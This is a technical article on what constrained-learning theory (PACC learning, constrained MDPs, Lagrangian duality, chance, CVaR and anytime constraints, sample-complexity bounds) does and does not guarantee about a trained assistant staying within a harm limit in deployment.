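# What constrained-learning theory guarantees about constraint satisfaction in deployment

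## Constraints in machine learning: the terms and the steps between training and use

In constrained learning, a developer trains a model to do well on one objective while keeping other measured quantities within set limits. For example, the developer of a chat assistant may want its answers to be as helpful as possible, with at most 1% of them harmful. Theorems describe when training can achieve this, but some apply to an optimal value, some to an average over many models, and some to a single final model. The question here is whether these theorems together guarantee that the assistant people end up using will stay within the 1% limit.

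Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $R_0(\theta)$ be the expected loss in helpfulness, and $R_1(\theta)$ the probability of a harmful answer to a prompt drawn at random from the training distribution, the source from which the developer collects prompts. The problem is then

$$P^\star=\min_\theta R_0(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_1(\theta)\le b,\qquad b=0.01.$$

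The inequality is the constraint and b is its threshold. The violation is the amount by which $R_1$ exceeds b, so a model with a harmful-answer rate of 1.4% has a violation of 0.4 percentage points. A model that meets every constraint is feasible, and one that meets each within a tolerance ε is approximately feasible. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gives the general form, which allows many constraints, each with its own data distribution. For example, the developer could measure helpfulness on everyday prompts and harm on prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful answers.

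*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) is a real example of constrained training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of answers to train a scoring model, which then guides the language model's training. Safe RLHF uses two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and constrains the average cost score to stay at or below a threshold. Because this average is a score rather than a percentage, a 1% limit on harmful answers does not translate directly into a threshold.

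### Decisions in sequence

An assistant in a long conversation, or an agent carrying out a task, makes many decisions, and each one affects what comes next. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Its ingredients, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, list them, are a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a starting distribution ρ, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward, and one or more constraint functions with their thresholds. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. With a cost function c, the problem is

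$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi(\rho)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ V_c^\pi(\rho)\le b,\qquad V_c^\pi(\rho)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the same discounted sum for the reward. Much of the literature uses a second reward that must reach at least b, which is the same problem with the sign changed.

Discounting changes what the threshold means. Suppose the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next reply, and a harmful reply has cost 1. A policy that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time at every turn has an expected discounted cost of 0.01/(1−γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99. A threshold of 1 therefore corresponds to a 1% rate, but a policy can meet it while giving harmful replies more often late in a conversation, where the weights $\gamma^t$ are small. The occupancy measure, $\nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$, is the discounted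 share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected cost is linear in this measure, and the duality results for CMDPs depend on that linearity.

### Multipliers, the dual problem and the Slater margin

Most methods for these problems fold the constraint into the objective. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=R_0(\theta)+\lambda\,(R_1(\theta)-b),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and λ is the multiplier, the price that training puts on each unit of violation. With several constraints there is one multiplier for each. Minimizing L for a fixed λ gives a lower bound on $P^\star$, because a feasible model has $R_1-b\le 0$ and the extra term can only reduce its total. The dual problem is the search for the multiplier with the tightest bound:

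$$D^\star=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\theta L(\theta,\lambda).$$

The duality gap is $P^\star-D^\star$, and strong duality means it is zero. In a CMDP, the objective is a reward to maximize, so the signs flip and the dual gives an upper bound on $P^\star$.

In practice, training alternates between updating the model to lower L and updating the multiplier by a step size η times the current violation, $\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\lambda+\eta(\hat R_1-b)\}$, where $\hat R_1$ is the rate on the data at hand. While the assistant's measured rate is 3%, λ keeps rising and harm gets more weight. Once the rate falls below 1%, λ shrinks and the weight shifts back toward helpfulness.

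The Slater margin measures how much room the constraint leaves:

$$\zeta=\max_\theta\,(b-R_1(\theta)).$$

If the safest model in the class answers harmfully 0.2% of the time, ζ is 0.008. With several constraints, ζ is the largest slack that one model can have in all of them at once. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) uses the same quantity for policies and distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of at most ε, from strict feasibility, which allows none. ζ matters much more for strict feasibility.

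### A constraint against a fixed penalty

The common alternative is to choose a weight $w$ by hand and minimize $R_0+wR_1$, which has the form of the Lagrangian without the threshold. Learning theory can guarantee that this weighted sum will be about as low on new data as in training, but Chamon and Ribeiro point out that this does not establish whether the model meets the requirement on $R_1$.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which no penalty weight produces the best feasible point. The problem is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The best feasible point is π/6, where cos x is 0.866. The penalized version minimizes cos x + w sin x instead. For every w below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the threshold. For every w above 1, it is at 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective,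 cos x = 1. At w = 1, both endpoints are minima. The dual value is 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.366.

Even when the duality gap is zero, maximizing reward minus a fixed weight times the cost may not identify the best policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, in which only the first step counts. The agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2. On the left, staying has a reward and cost of 0, while moving right has a reward and cost of 1. On the right, the agent gets a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost may not exceed 0, so the best policy moves right from the left state a quarter of the time, for an expected reward of 0.4. With a fixed weight w on the cost, moving is worth 1 − w. If w is below 1, the agent always moves and exceeds the cost limit by 0.6. If w is above 1, it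 never moves, and the expected reward drops to 0.2. At w = 1, the optimal multiplier, every policy scores the same, so the weighted objective doesn't distinguish the best one from the rest. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) draws the same conclusion from a different example, and responds by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent acts.

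Ramirez and colleagues provide small-scale evidence of how much this matters in ordinary training. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, the Lagrangian method hit the target 15 times. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good penalty weight. But on the cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method does not converge, and the method finds π/6 only after they damp the multiplier updates.

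Penalties are still useful in some cases. For convex problems, a correct penalty weight exists, though it still has to be found. For a preference, there may be no threshold to enforce. A problem can also combine a penalty with a constraint. The formulation of Safe RLHF in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) has both a constraint on expected cost and a fixed penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

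### Where the theory comes from

Work on sequential decision problems with constraints grew out of control and operations research. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave a unified treatment of a controller that minimizes one cost subject to limits on others, where typical quantities are delays and throughput. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already used the Lagrangian approach.

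The statistical side goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who asked for an algorithm that, with high probability, finds a rule with small error, whatever the distribution of the examples. The field now calls this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". From 2019 Chamon, Paternain, Ribeiro and colleagues brought the two lines together. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved what the title announces, for bounded rewards and a positive Slater margin. A year later Chamon and Ribeiro defined PACC learning, with the extra C for "constrained". A class of models is PACC learnable if, for every ε and δ, enough data yields a model $\hat\theta$ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

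$$R_0(\hat\theta)\le P^\star+\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad R_1(\hat\theta)\le b+\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.002, an assistant that answers harmfully 1.2% of the time still counts as a success.

Near-PACC learning adds an error that more data does not remove. In Chamon and Ribeiro's definition, this error affects only the objective. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, also apply the term to results in which the error affects the constraints, which is much more concerning for a safety requirement.

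### From the requirement to the model in use

There are several objects between what the developer wants and what users encounter, and a guarantee about one applies to the next only if something connects the two.

| Object | In the example | What connects it to the object above |
|---|---|---|
| Intended requirement | The assistant rarely harms anyone | – |
| Measured cost | A scorer's verdict on each answer | No theorem |
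| Expected cost on the training distribution | Average verdict over all prompts from that source | No theorem: the developer chooses the average and the source |
| Cost on the sample | Average verdict on the prompts collected | Sample bounds |
| What the optimizer reaches | The models and multipliers that training produces | Duality and convergence theorems |
| Model returned | The one model saved at the end | Theorems for mixture policies and for last iterates |
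| Model in use | That model, with real users | Theorems for specified kinds of change only |

The top of the table has the weakest support. A developer can test how often a cost model agrees with human labels, but no theorem shows that the labels capture the harm the requirement is meant to prevent. Chamon and Ribeiro concede that models learned under constraints are "not necessarily safe or fair", since much depends on the choice of constraints.

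Sampling has the most developed theory. Nobody can compute the expected cost, because the data distribution is unknown, but sample bounds limit how far it can be from the average cost on the data. Chamon and Ribeiro proved in 2020 that solving the constrained problem on enough samples gives a PACC solution, but *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case where the sampled problem is almost surely wrong. The Slater margin also depends on the data distribution, so Rahimi and colleagues argue that guarantees of this type hold only for a restricted set of distributions, even when papers state them for all.

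Convergence theorems for the optimizer differ in which quantity they bound. The theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro assumes that training can nearly minimize the Lagrangian for any multipliers, and shows that the final value of the Lagrangian is near $P^\star$. Vaswani and colleagues note that the corresponding theorem of Paternain and colleagues also bounds the Lagrangian, whereas their own theorem bounds reward and violation separately. A Lagrangian value near $P^\star$ does not guarantee a small violation. In the two-state example at λ = 1, the policy that always moves right has a Lagrangian value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, exactly the constrained optimum, but its violation is 0.6.

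Many theorems cover not a single model but a mixture policy, in which the developer stores every policy from training and draws one at random to follow. In the two-state example, drawing "always move" a quarter of the time and "never move" otherwise meets the threshold on average, but one draw in four yields a policy that far exceeds it. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures for safety-critical uses for this reason. Rahimi and colleagues trace the difficulty of returning a single model to the dual problem. Without convexity, the dual problem determines only an average cost across several near-optimal models, not the cost of any one of them. Some theorems do cover the last iterate, the single policy training ends with, but they require further assumptions and mostly apply to small or simply parametrized problems.

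Once the assistant is in use, its parameters may be unchanged, but its prompts differ from those in training. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue for constraints, acknowledge that a model may appear compliant in development and violate its requirement in deployment, and add that penalties have the same problem. Theorems help when the developer can describe the possible change beforehand. A developer can also skip the steps in the middle of the table by testing the trained model on fresh prompts, which bounds that model's expected cost regardless of how training went. The bound applies only to the scorer and the source of prompts used in the test, so it doesn't establish whether the scorer measures the right thing or whether the result carries over to real users.

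## A constraint on an average and a limit on each case

Nearly all the theorems in this field bound an expectation. For example, the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues and the sample bounds of Vaswani and colleagues apply to constraints on an average over everything that can happen when a policy runs. A safety requirement usually concerns single cases, such as one conversation or one user, and a limit on the average implies little about any one of them.

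### What an average allows

Suppose a constraint limits an agent's expected cost to 25 per episode, where an episode is one complete run of a task. A policy with a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 2.5% has an expected cost of 0.025 × 1,000 = 25. It meets the constraint exactly, as does a policy with a cost of 25 in every episode.

If the cost C of an episode cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits how often high costs occur:

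$$\Pr(C\ge t)\le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{t}\le\frac{25}{t}.$$

For t = 1,000 the bound is 2.5%, exactly the rate in the example, so the average alone cannot imply a stronger bound. When t is just above the budget, the bound rules out very little. For t = 26 it is about 96%, and a policy that has a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest does meet the constraint. An agent can therefore stay within its budget on average while exceeding it in nearly every episode. The bound does not hold if costs can be negative.

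The same arithmetic applies to subgroups. An assistant with an overall harmful-answer rate of 1% could give harmful answers to 20% of the prompts from a group that makes up 5% of the traffic, if it gave none to anyone else. If a group makes up 1% of the traffic or less, every answer it gets could be harmful without breaking the overall limit. The developer can add a constraint for each group, but this protects only the groups the developer thought of, and each constraint still limits only the average within its group. Each one also needs data from its group, and collecting 1,000 prompts from a group with 5% of the traffic means randomly sampling about 20,000.

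### Pointwise constraints

A pointwise constraint limits the loss on each input x with label y:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\le c\quad\text{for almost every }(x,y),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and "almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, any c below 1 excludes harmful answers in every subgroup. Chamon and Ribeiro tried a constraint of this kind on a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without it, a small neural network would have changed its prediction for about 8% of the test cases if the person's gender had been different. They then limited how far the prediction could shift for each person, and the resulting classifier was insensitive to gender in over 99% of the test set.

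Training with a limit on each case needs a multiplier for every sample instead of one for the whole constraint. The duality result still holds, but it requires convex losses and a network that can approximate the ideal function closely at every input, whereas closeness on average is enough for average constraints. The guarantee on new data is weaker than the formula, because PACC learning allows the limit to be violated on a set of inputs with probability ε.

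### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write it as

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where d is the budget and δ the allowed probability of exceeding it. With d = 25 and δ = 1%, the policy that costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes fails. The size of the excess makes no difference, however, so a policy that costs a million in 1% of episodes passes.

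The 1% limit on harmful answers is already a simple chance constraint, since a probability is the expectation of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Chance constraints are harder to handle when the event depends on a whole episode. For example, an episode might have two steps and a budget of 1, with one action that costs 1 and another that costs nothing. One policy flips a coin to choose its first action and then repeats it, so the total cost is 0 or 2. Another flips a coin and then switches, so the total is always 1. Both policies take each action half the time at each step, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected cost, but the first exceeds the budget in half of all episodes and the second never does. The occupancy measure therefore doesn't determine whether a policy meets a chance constraint of this kind, and the usual duality argument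 for CMDPs no longer applies.

Adding the remaining budget to the state repairs this. The state then records whether the budget has been exceeded, so the probability of exceeding it is again an expected cost, but the number of states can become enormous. Tracking the accumulated cost takes time polynomial in the budget itself, which is exponential in the number of digits needed to write it down. Haase and Kiefer (2014) proved in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* that deciding whether any policy stays within a budget with a given probability is EXP-complete in general, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. Finding a deterministic policy that meets even a single chance constraint is NP-hard, as McMahan (2024) notes in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, which means it is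 at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general algorithm is known.

Data is less of an obstacle than computation. For finitely many states and actions, with a bounded number of possible next states, Lu and Yi prove that about

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

samples for each state-action pair are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Here ε is the allowed loss of reward, and ρ is how far below δ the violation probability of the comparison policy must lie. With high probability, the policy that their method returns satisfies the original chance constraint. But the result assumes a solver for the planning problem, which is the computationally hard part.

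A developer can also enforce a chance constraint indirectly, by tightening a constraint on an expectation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constrains a cost so that, without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then also at most δ. The duality theory for expected costs still applies, but the tightened constraint can be very conservative. With 100-step episodes and δ = 1%, a policy with a 1% chance of spending the whole episode in an unsafe state, and otherwise staying safe, meets the chance constraint. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, which is a hundred times the tightened limit.

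### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst share α of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, so at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. For the policy that costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes, half of the worst 5% of episodes cost 1,000 and half cost nothing, so CVaR at 5% is 500, twenty times the budget of 25. Keeping CVaR at or below 25 ensures that no more than 5% of episodes cost over 25. Unlike a chance constraint, it also limits severity, because if costs are nonnegative, an episode that costs 1,000 can occur at most 0.125% of the time. However, only about one episode in twenty falls in the tail, so estimating the tail mean takes far more data than estimating the ordinary mean.

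*Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis, 2022) proves strong duality for CVaR and other convex risk measures, even when the underlying problem is not convex. The theorem excludes value at risk, the quantile that a chance constraint limits, because that measure is not convex. It covers problems with one decision per observation, not a sequence of decisions, and it requires the constraint to average outcomes within each situation before applying CVaR across situations. If the situations are users and the outcomes are answers to their prompts, such a constraint would limit the average harm rate among the worst-served 5% of users, but not the harm in a single answer. The developer would not have to identify those users.

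Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis show by a counterexample that the averaging step is necessary. A policy picks a number between 0 and 1 in each case. Picking 1 gives a loss of −1 and a cost of 1, picking 0 gives no loss or cost, and the numbers in between reduce the loss by less per unit of cost. If CVaR at 5%, applied to every outcome, must be at most 0.5, a policy can pick 1 in only 2.5% of cases, for an expected loss of −0.025. The dual value is −0.5, the loss from picking 1 in half of all cases, which would give a CVaR of 1, twice the limit. The duality gap is therefore 0.475.

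### Limits at every step

An expected cost measured from the start of an episode can also hide what happens partway through, because low early costs can offset high later ones. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected cost of what is still to come, after every history h that the policy can reach:

$$V_c^\pi(h)\le\theta(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the current state and θ sets a threshold for each state. For instance, a robot that has entered a narrow passage near people must have an acceptable collision risk from there on, however safe the average trip is.

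Policies may now need memory. In one example by Gan and Mandal, two starting states lead to the same third state, where one action has a reward and cost of 1. The threshold is 0 at the first starting state and 1 at the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the rewarding action, but one that also depends on the starting state can take it after starting in the second, which is half the time. Finding even an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, but Gan and Mandal give a polynomial-time algorithm for policies with memory, with small errors in reward and in each constraint. Each limit still applies only to expected cost, so with a threshold of 25, a policy may have a 2.5% chance of taking an action that costs 1,000 at its last step.

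Almost-sure constraints remove the expectation altogether. The version in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the total discounted cost to stay within the threshold with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within the budget B at every step k of an episode with H steps:

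$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for all }k\le H\Big]=1.$$

A limit on the total cost differs from a limit on the running total at every step when costs can be negative. If cost is fuel used and refuelling has a negative cost, a route may end within budget even though the tank would have run dry on the way. In their words, "a car cannot run on expected or future gas".

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. At each step, the agent takes or leaves an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The best policy then solves the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With two or more such constraints, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, and so is finding one with approximately optimal reward.

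Under an anytime constraint, the best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. If the only item weighs 10, an agent with a budget of 10 can take it, but one with a budget of 9.99 gets nothing. Under an expected-cost constraint, the second agent could take the item 99.9% of the time. Duality theorems that need a positive Slater margin don't apply here. An anytime constraint is equivalent to requiring a violation probability of at most 0, and no policy can have a probability below 0, so the margin is zero.

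Some workable methods use no multipliers. McMahan and Zhu add the cumulative cost to the state and allow only actions that cannot break the budget, which turns the problem into an ordinary unconstrained one. This is efficient when costs need few digits. In other cases, they round the costs. If the largest possible cost is not too big, the resulting policy earns at least the optimal reward but may exceed the budget by a small tolerance. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in 2 seconds. A developer who cannot accept any excess can run the approximation with a smaller budget, but the reward may then drop sharply.

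McMahan's later work improves on this for a single constraint. Its algorithm rounds rewards instead of costs, so it can find a near-optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time without exceeding the budget. It handles anytime, almost-sure and expected-cost constraints, but not chance constraints or combinations of several constraints, because approximating the best deterministic policy is provably hard for those.

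Some requirements set a limit on each step separately, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) says these make learning much harder than cumulative limits do, and that developers often enforce them with external safety filters.

All these algorithms need to know which outcomes are possible, and samples alone may not reveal that. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, in general, samples cannot certify that an agent will reach a goal with probability 1 unless there is a known lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. The same problem affects claims that a violation will never happen, because a violation can be too rare to have appeared yet, however many clean episodes have been observed.

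### When an average is the right target

For many budgets, the average is the right quantity to control. If a fleet of devices shares an energy supply, a device that uses little leaves more for the others, so a limit on each device would waste capacity. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, consider it standard to let good and bad episodes offset each other when the constraint is a budget or a long-run average. They add that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

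Even for a resource, it matters whether the fluctuations average out in time. In Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis's wireless example, the limit on total power applies to its expected value. Signal strength has a fast component, which varies many times within one transmission block, and a slow component, which depends on distance and obstacles. They average service quality over the fast component but apply a risk measure to the slow one, because a user behind a building may stay there for the whole call.

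Limiting the average cost is appropriate for safety if one episode with a cost of 1,000 is no worse than forty with a cost of 25 each. This may be reasonable for minor, reversible errors spread evenly over users, such as unnecessary refusals. It is wrong when the harm is irreversible or falls on particular people, since harmless answers to other users do not help the person who was harmed. It is also wrong when damage grows faster than the cost score. A developer could in principle give disasters much higher scores, but the expected cost would then depend on events so rare that the training data may contain none of them.

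## How many samples approximate and strict feasibility need

Even when an average is the right quantity to limit, a developer can only estimate it from data. If the assistant gives harmful answers to at most 1% of the collected prompts, its rate of harmful answers over all prompts from the same source may still be higher. Learning theory gives sample sizes that keep this difference small. These sizes depend heavily on whether the developer can accept a small violation of the limit or none.

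### PACC learning in full

For one average constraint, PACC learning requires a loss within ε of the optimum and a violation of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The full definition by Chamon and Ribeiro also covers several average and pointwise constraints. For every ε and δ, there must be a single sample size N(ε, δ) that is enough whatever the distributions are, and the near-optimal model $\hat\theta$ must satisfy

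$$R_i(\hat\theta)\le b_i+\varepsilon\quad\text{for each average constraint } i,$$

$$\Pr\big[\ell_j(f_{\hat\theta}(x),y)\le c_j\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for each pointwise constraint } j.$$

For an average constraint, the tolerance ε is how far the average may exceed its threshold. For a pointwise constraint, ε is the share of cases in which the limit may be violated, and those violations can be of any size.

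The first theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro concerns the most obvious way to learn under constraints. The learner replaces each expectation with the average over the sample, keeps the original thresholds, and returns the best model that meets them. A pointwise constraint must hold at every sampled case. The theorem says that if the losses are bounded, this works with

$$N\ge C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

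samples from each distribution. C is a constant that is the same for all problems, and d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. Learning without constraints needs a sample of the same order, so Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constraints do not make learning harder, as far as the amount of data is concerned.

The proof uses uniform convergence. With this many samples, the sample average of a loss is within ε of its expectation for every model in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound must cover every model because training chooses the model after seeing the data, and may choose one whose harm rate is low on the sample only by chance. The returned model has a sample rate of at most b, so its true rate is at most b + ε, which is approximate feasibility. For a pointwise constraint, the same argument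 applies to the share of cases that meet the limit. That share is 1 on the sample, so it is at least 1 − ε under the distribution. Each constraint adds its own chance of failure δ, but a developer with m constraints can keep the total at most δ by using δ/m for each, which adds only log m to the numerator.

For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10¹⁰ samples from each distribution, ignoring the constant factor. The confidence level hardly matters, because lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ raises log(1/δ) from 4.6 to 20.7, which is negligible next to d. Chamon and Ribeiro also give an explicit version of the bound, with an extra factor that grows with the logarithm of N. For losses between 0 and 1, this version guarantees an error of about 0.05 with 10¹⁰ samples and requires about 2.7 × 10¹¹ to guarantee 0.01.

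Even then, a tolerance of 0.01 is as large as the assistant's threshold, so a model with a harmful-answer rate of 2% would pass. With ε = 0.002, the simple formula gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ samples. Large language models have billions of parameters or more, and the VC dimension of common network types grows at least in proportion to the number of parameters. Networks may need far less data than the bound gives, because it is a sufficient condition that covers the worst possible distribution. In practice, networks trained on far fewer samples often perform about as well on new data as on their training data. But the developer of a large network can't use the theorem to determine whether a realistic sample is big enough. The term d appears in the bound because the model is chosen after seeing the data, so a test of one finished model on fresh prompts avoids it.

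### When the best model lies on the threshold

According to the theorem, every solution of the sample problem is both near-optimal and approximately feasible. A class of two models is enough to test this. Model A has a helpfulness loss of 0.1 and a harmful-answer rate of exactly 1%. Model B has a loss of 0.3 and a rate of 0.2%. With a threshold of 1%, A is feasible and has the lower loss, so $P^\star$ = 0.1.

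In about 47% of samples of 10,000 prompts, A gives more than 100 harmful answers, so the learner rejects A and returns B, whose loss is 0.2 above the optimum. With a million prompts, this happens 49.7% of the time. More data makes the estimate of A's rate more precise, but the true rate lies exactly on the threshold, so the estimate still exceeds the threshold about half the time. The class satisfies the theorem's assumptions because its losses are bounded and its VC dimension is at most 1. Yet the claim fails for any ε below 0.2 and δ below 0.47, however large the sample is.

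The error is in the near-optimality part of the proof, which Chamon and Ribeiro give in an appendix. They write that near-optimality follows "immediately" from uniform convergence. Written out, with $\theta^\star$ for the best feasible model and hats for sample averages, the argument would be

$$R_0(\hat\theta)\le\hat R_0(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\le\hat R_0(\theta^\star)+\varepsilon\le R_0(\theta^\star)+2\varepsilon.$$

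The middle step requires the returned model to do at least as well on the sample as $\theta^\star$. This is true by definition without constraints, but with them it is guaranteed only if $\theta^\star$ also meets the constraints on the sample, which the proof never establishes. Pointwise constraints don't cause this problem because $\theta^\star$ meets them except on a set of probability zero, so it meets them on the whole sample with probability 1. None of the three published conference reviews of the paper by Chamon and Ribeiro mentions the gap, and one reviewer calls all the claims sound.

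Loosening the threshold on the sample repairs the result. Suppose the learner uses b + ε/2 instead of b, and has enough data for a uniform error of ε/2. Then:

- $\theta^\star$ meets the loosened constraint, because its true rate is at most b and its sample rate is at most ε/2 higher.
- The returned model has a true rate of at most b + ε/2 + ε/2 = b + ε.
- The chain of inequalities now holds with ε/2 in place of ε, so the loss is at most $P^\star$ + ε.

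Halving the error takes four times as many samples, which does not change the order of the bound. Chamon and Ribeiro's broader conclusion that every class learnable without constraints is PACC learnable therefore still holds, but with a slightly different learner.

In the two-model example with ε = 0.002, the loosened threshold is 1.1%. The learner now rejects A in about 15% of samples of 10,000 prompts, and almost never in samples of a million. But a third model with a true rate of 1.08% would usually pass too, and the learner would return it if it were more helpful than A. Loosening the threshold therefore makes actual violations more likely, although they stay within the tolerance.

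A developer who accepts no violation has to make the sample threshold stricter instead. With only A and B to choose from, the learner then returns B, even though A is feasible. No learner can avoid this problem for every distribution. If A's true rate were 1.0001% instead of 1%, A would be infeasible and B would be the only acceptable answer. Telling these two cases apart takes on the order of 10 billion prompts, and the difference could be smaller still. So no sample size guarantees both near-optimal loss and zero violation for every distribution, even though B always has plenty of slack.

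The difficulty disappears if the developer may choose between the models at random for each prompt and the constraint applies to the average result. Suppose A's measured rate is 1.01% and B's is 0.2%. Sending about 1.2% of prompts to B lowers the measured average to 1% and raises the expected loss by only about 0.0025. A small error in the measured rate then causes a small loss in performance instead of a jump. Policies in a CMDP can combine behaviours in this way, which makes strict feasibility possible, though it requires more samples than approximate feasibility.

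### Relaxed and strict bounds for CMDPs

Vaswani and colleagues study CMDPs with S states and A actions, where the learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. The learner can choose any state and action, and a simulator returns a random next state. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, then solves the estimated CMDP with a shifted threshold. Relaxed and strict feasibility both require a reward within ε of the optimum, and both need to hold only with high probability over the samples.

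Many applications have no simulator, so the agent has to reach a state before it can learn what happens there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) gives bounds for this online setting, where the agent learns by playing episodes of H steps. The method gives the agent a bonus for trying uncertain actions, and re-estimates transition probabilities whenever the number of visits to a state-action pair has doubled. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator results to several constraints.

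The table below gives the amount of data that suffices, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Amounts are in sampled transitions for the rows with a simulator and in episodes for the online row.

| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
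| Online episodes, one constraint (Liu and colleagues) | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Simulator, m constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | $\dfrac{m\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{m^3SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

In the first two rows, the relaxed bound matches what learning without any constraint requires in the worst case. A constraint with a small tolerance therefore requires essentially no extra data. The strict bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ² in the online setting. For H = 100 and a Slater margin of ζ = 1, this factor is 10,000. With 100 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the formulas give about a billion episodes for relaxed feasibility and 10 trillion for strict feasibility.

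The ratio depends only on the slack ζ as a share of the largest possible cost of an episode, which is H if each step costs at most 1. When costs are nonnegative, the slack cannot exceed the threshold, so a low threshold keeps this share small. Suppose the assistant gives 100 replies per conversation, each harmful reply has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average of 1% harmful replies. The threshold is then 1 per conversation, so ζ is at most 1 and the ratio is at least 10,000. If the safest policy has a harm rate of 0.2%, ζ is 0.8 and the ratio is 15,625. These figures compare two general bounds, so a particular problem with rare costs may be easier than they suggest.

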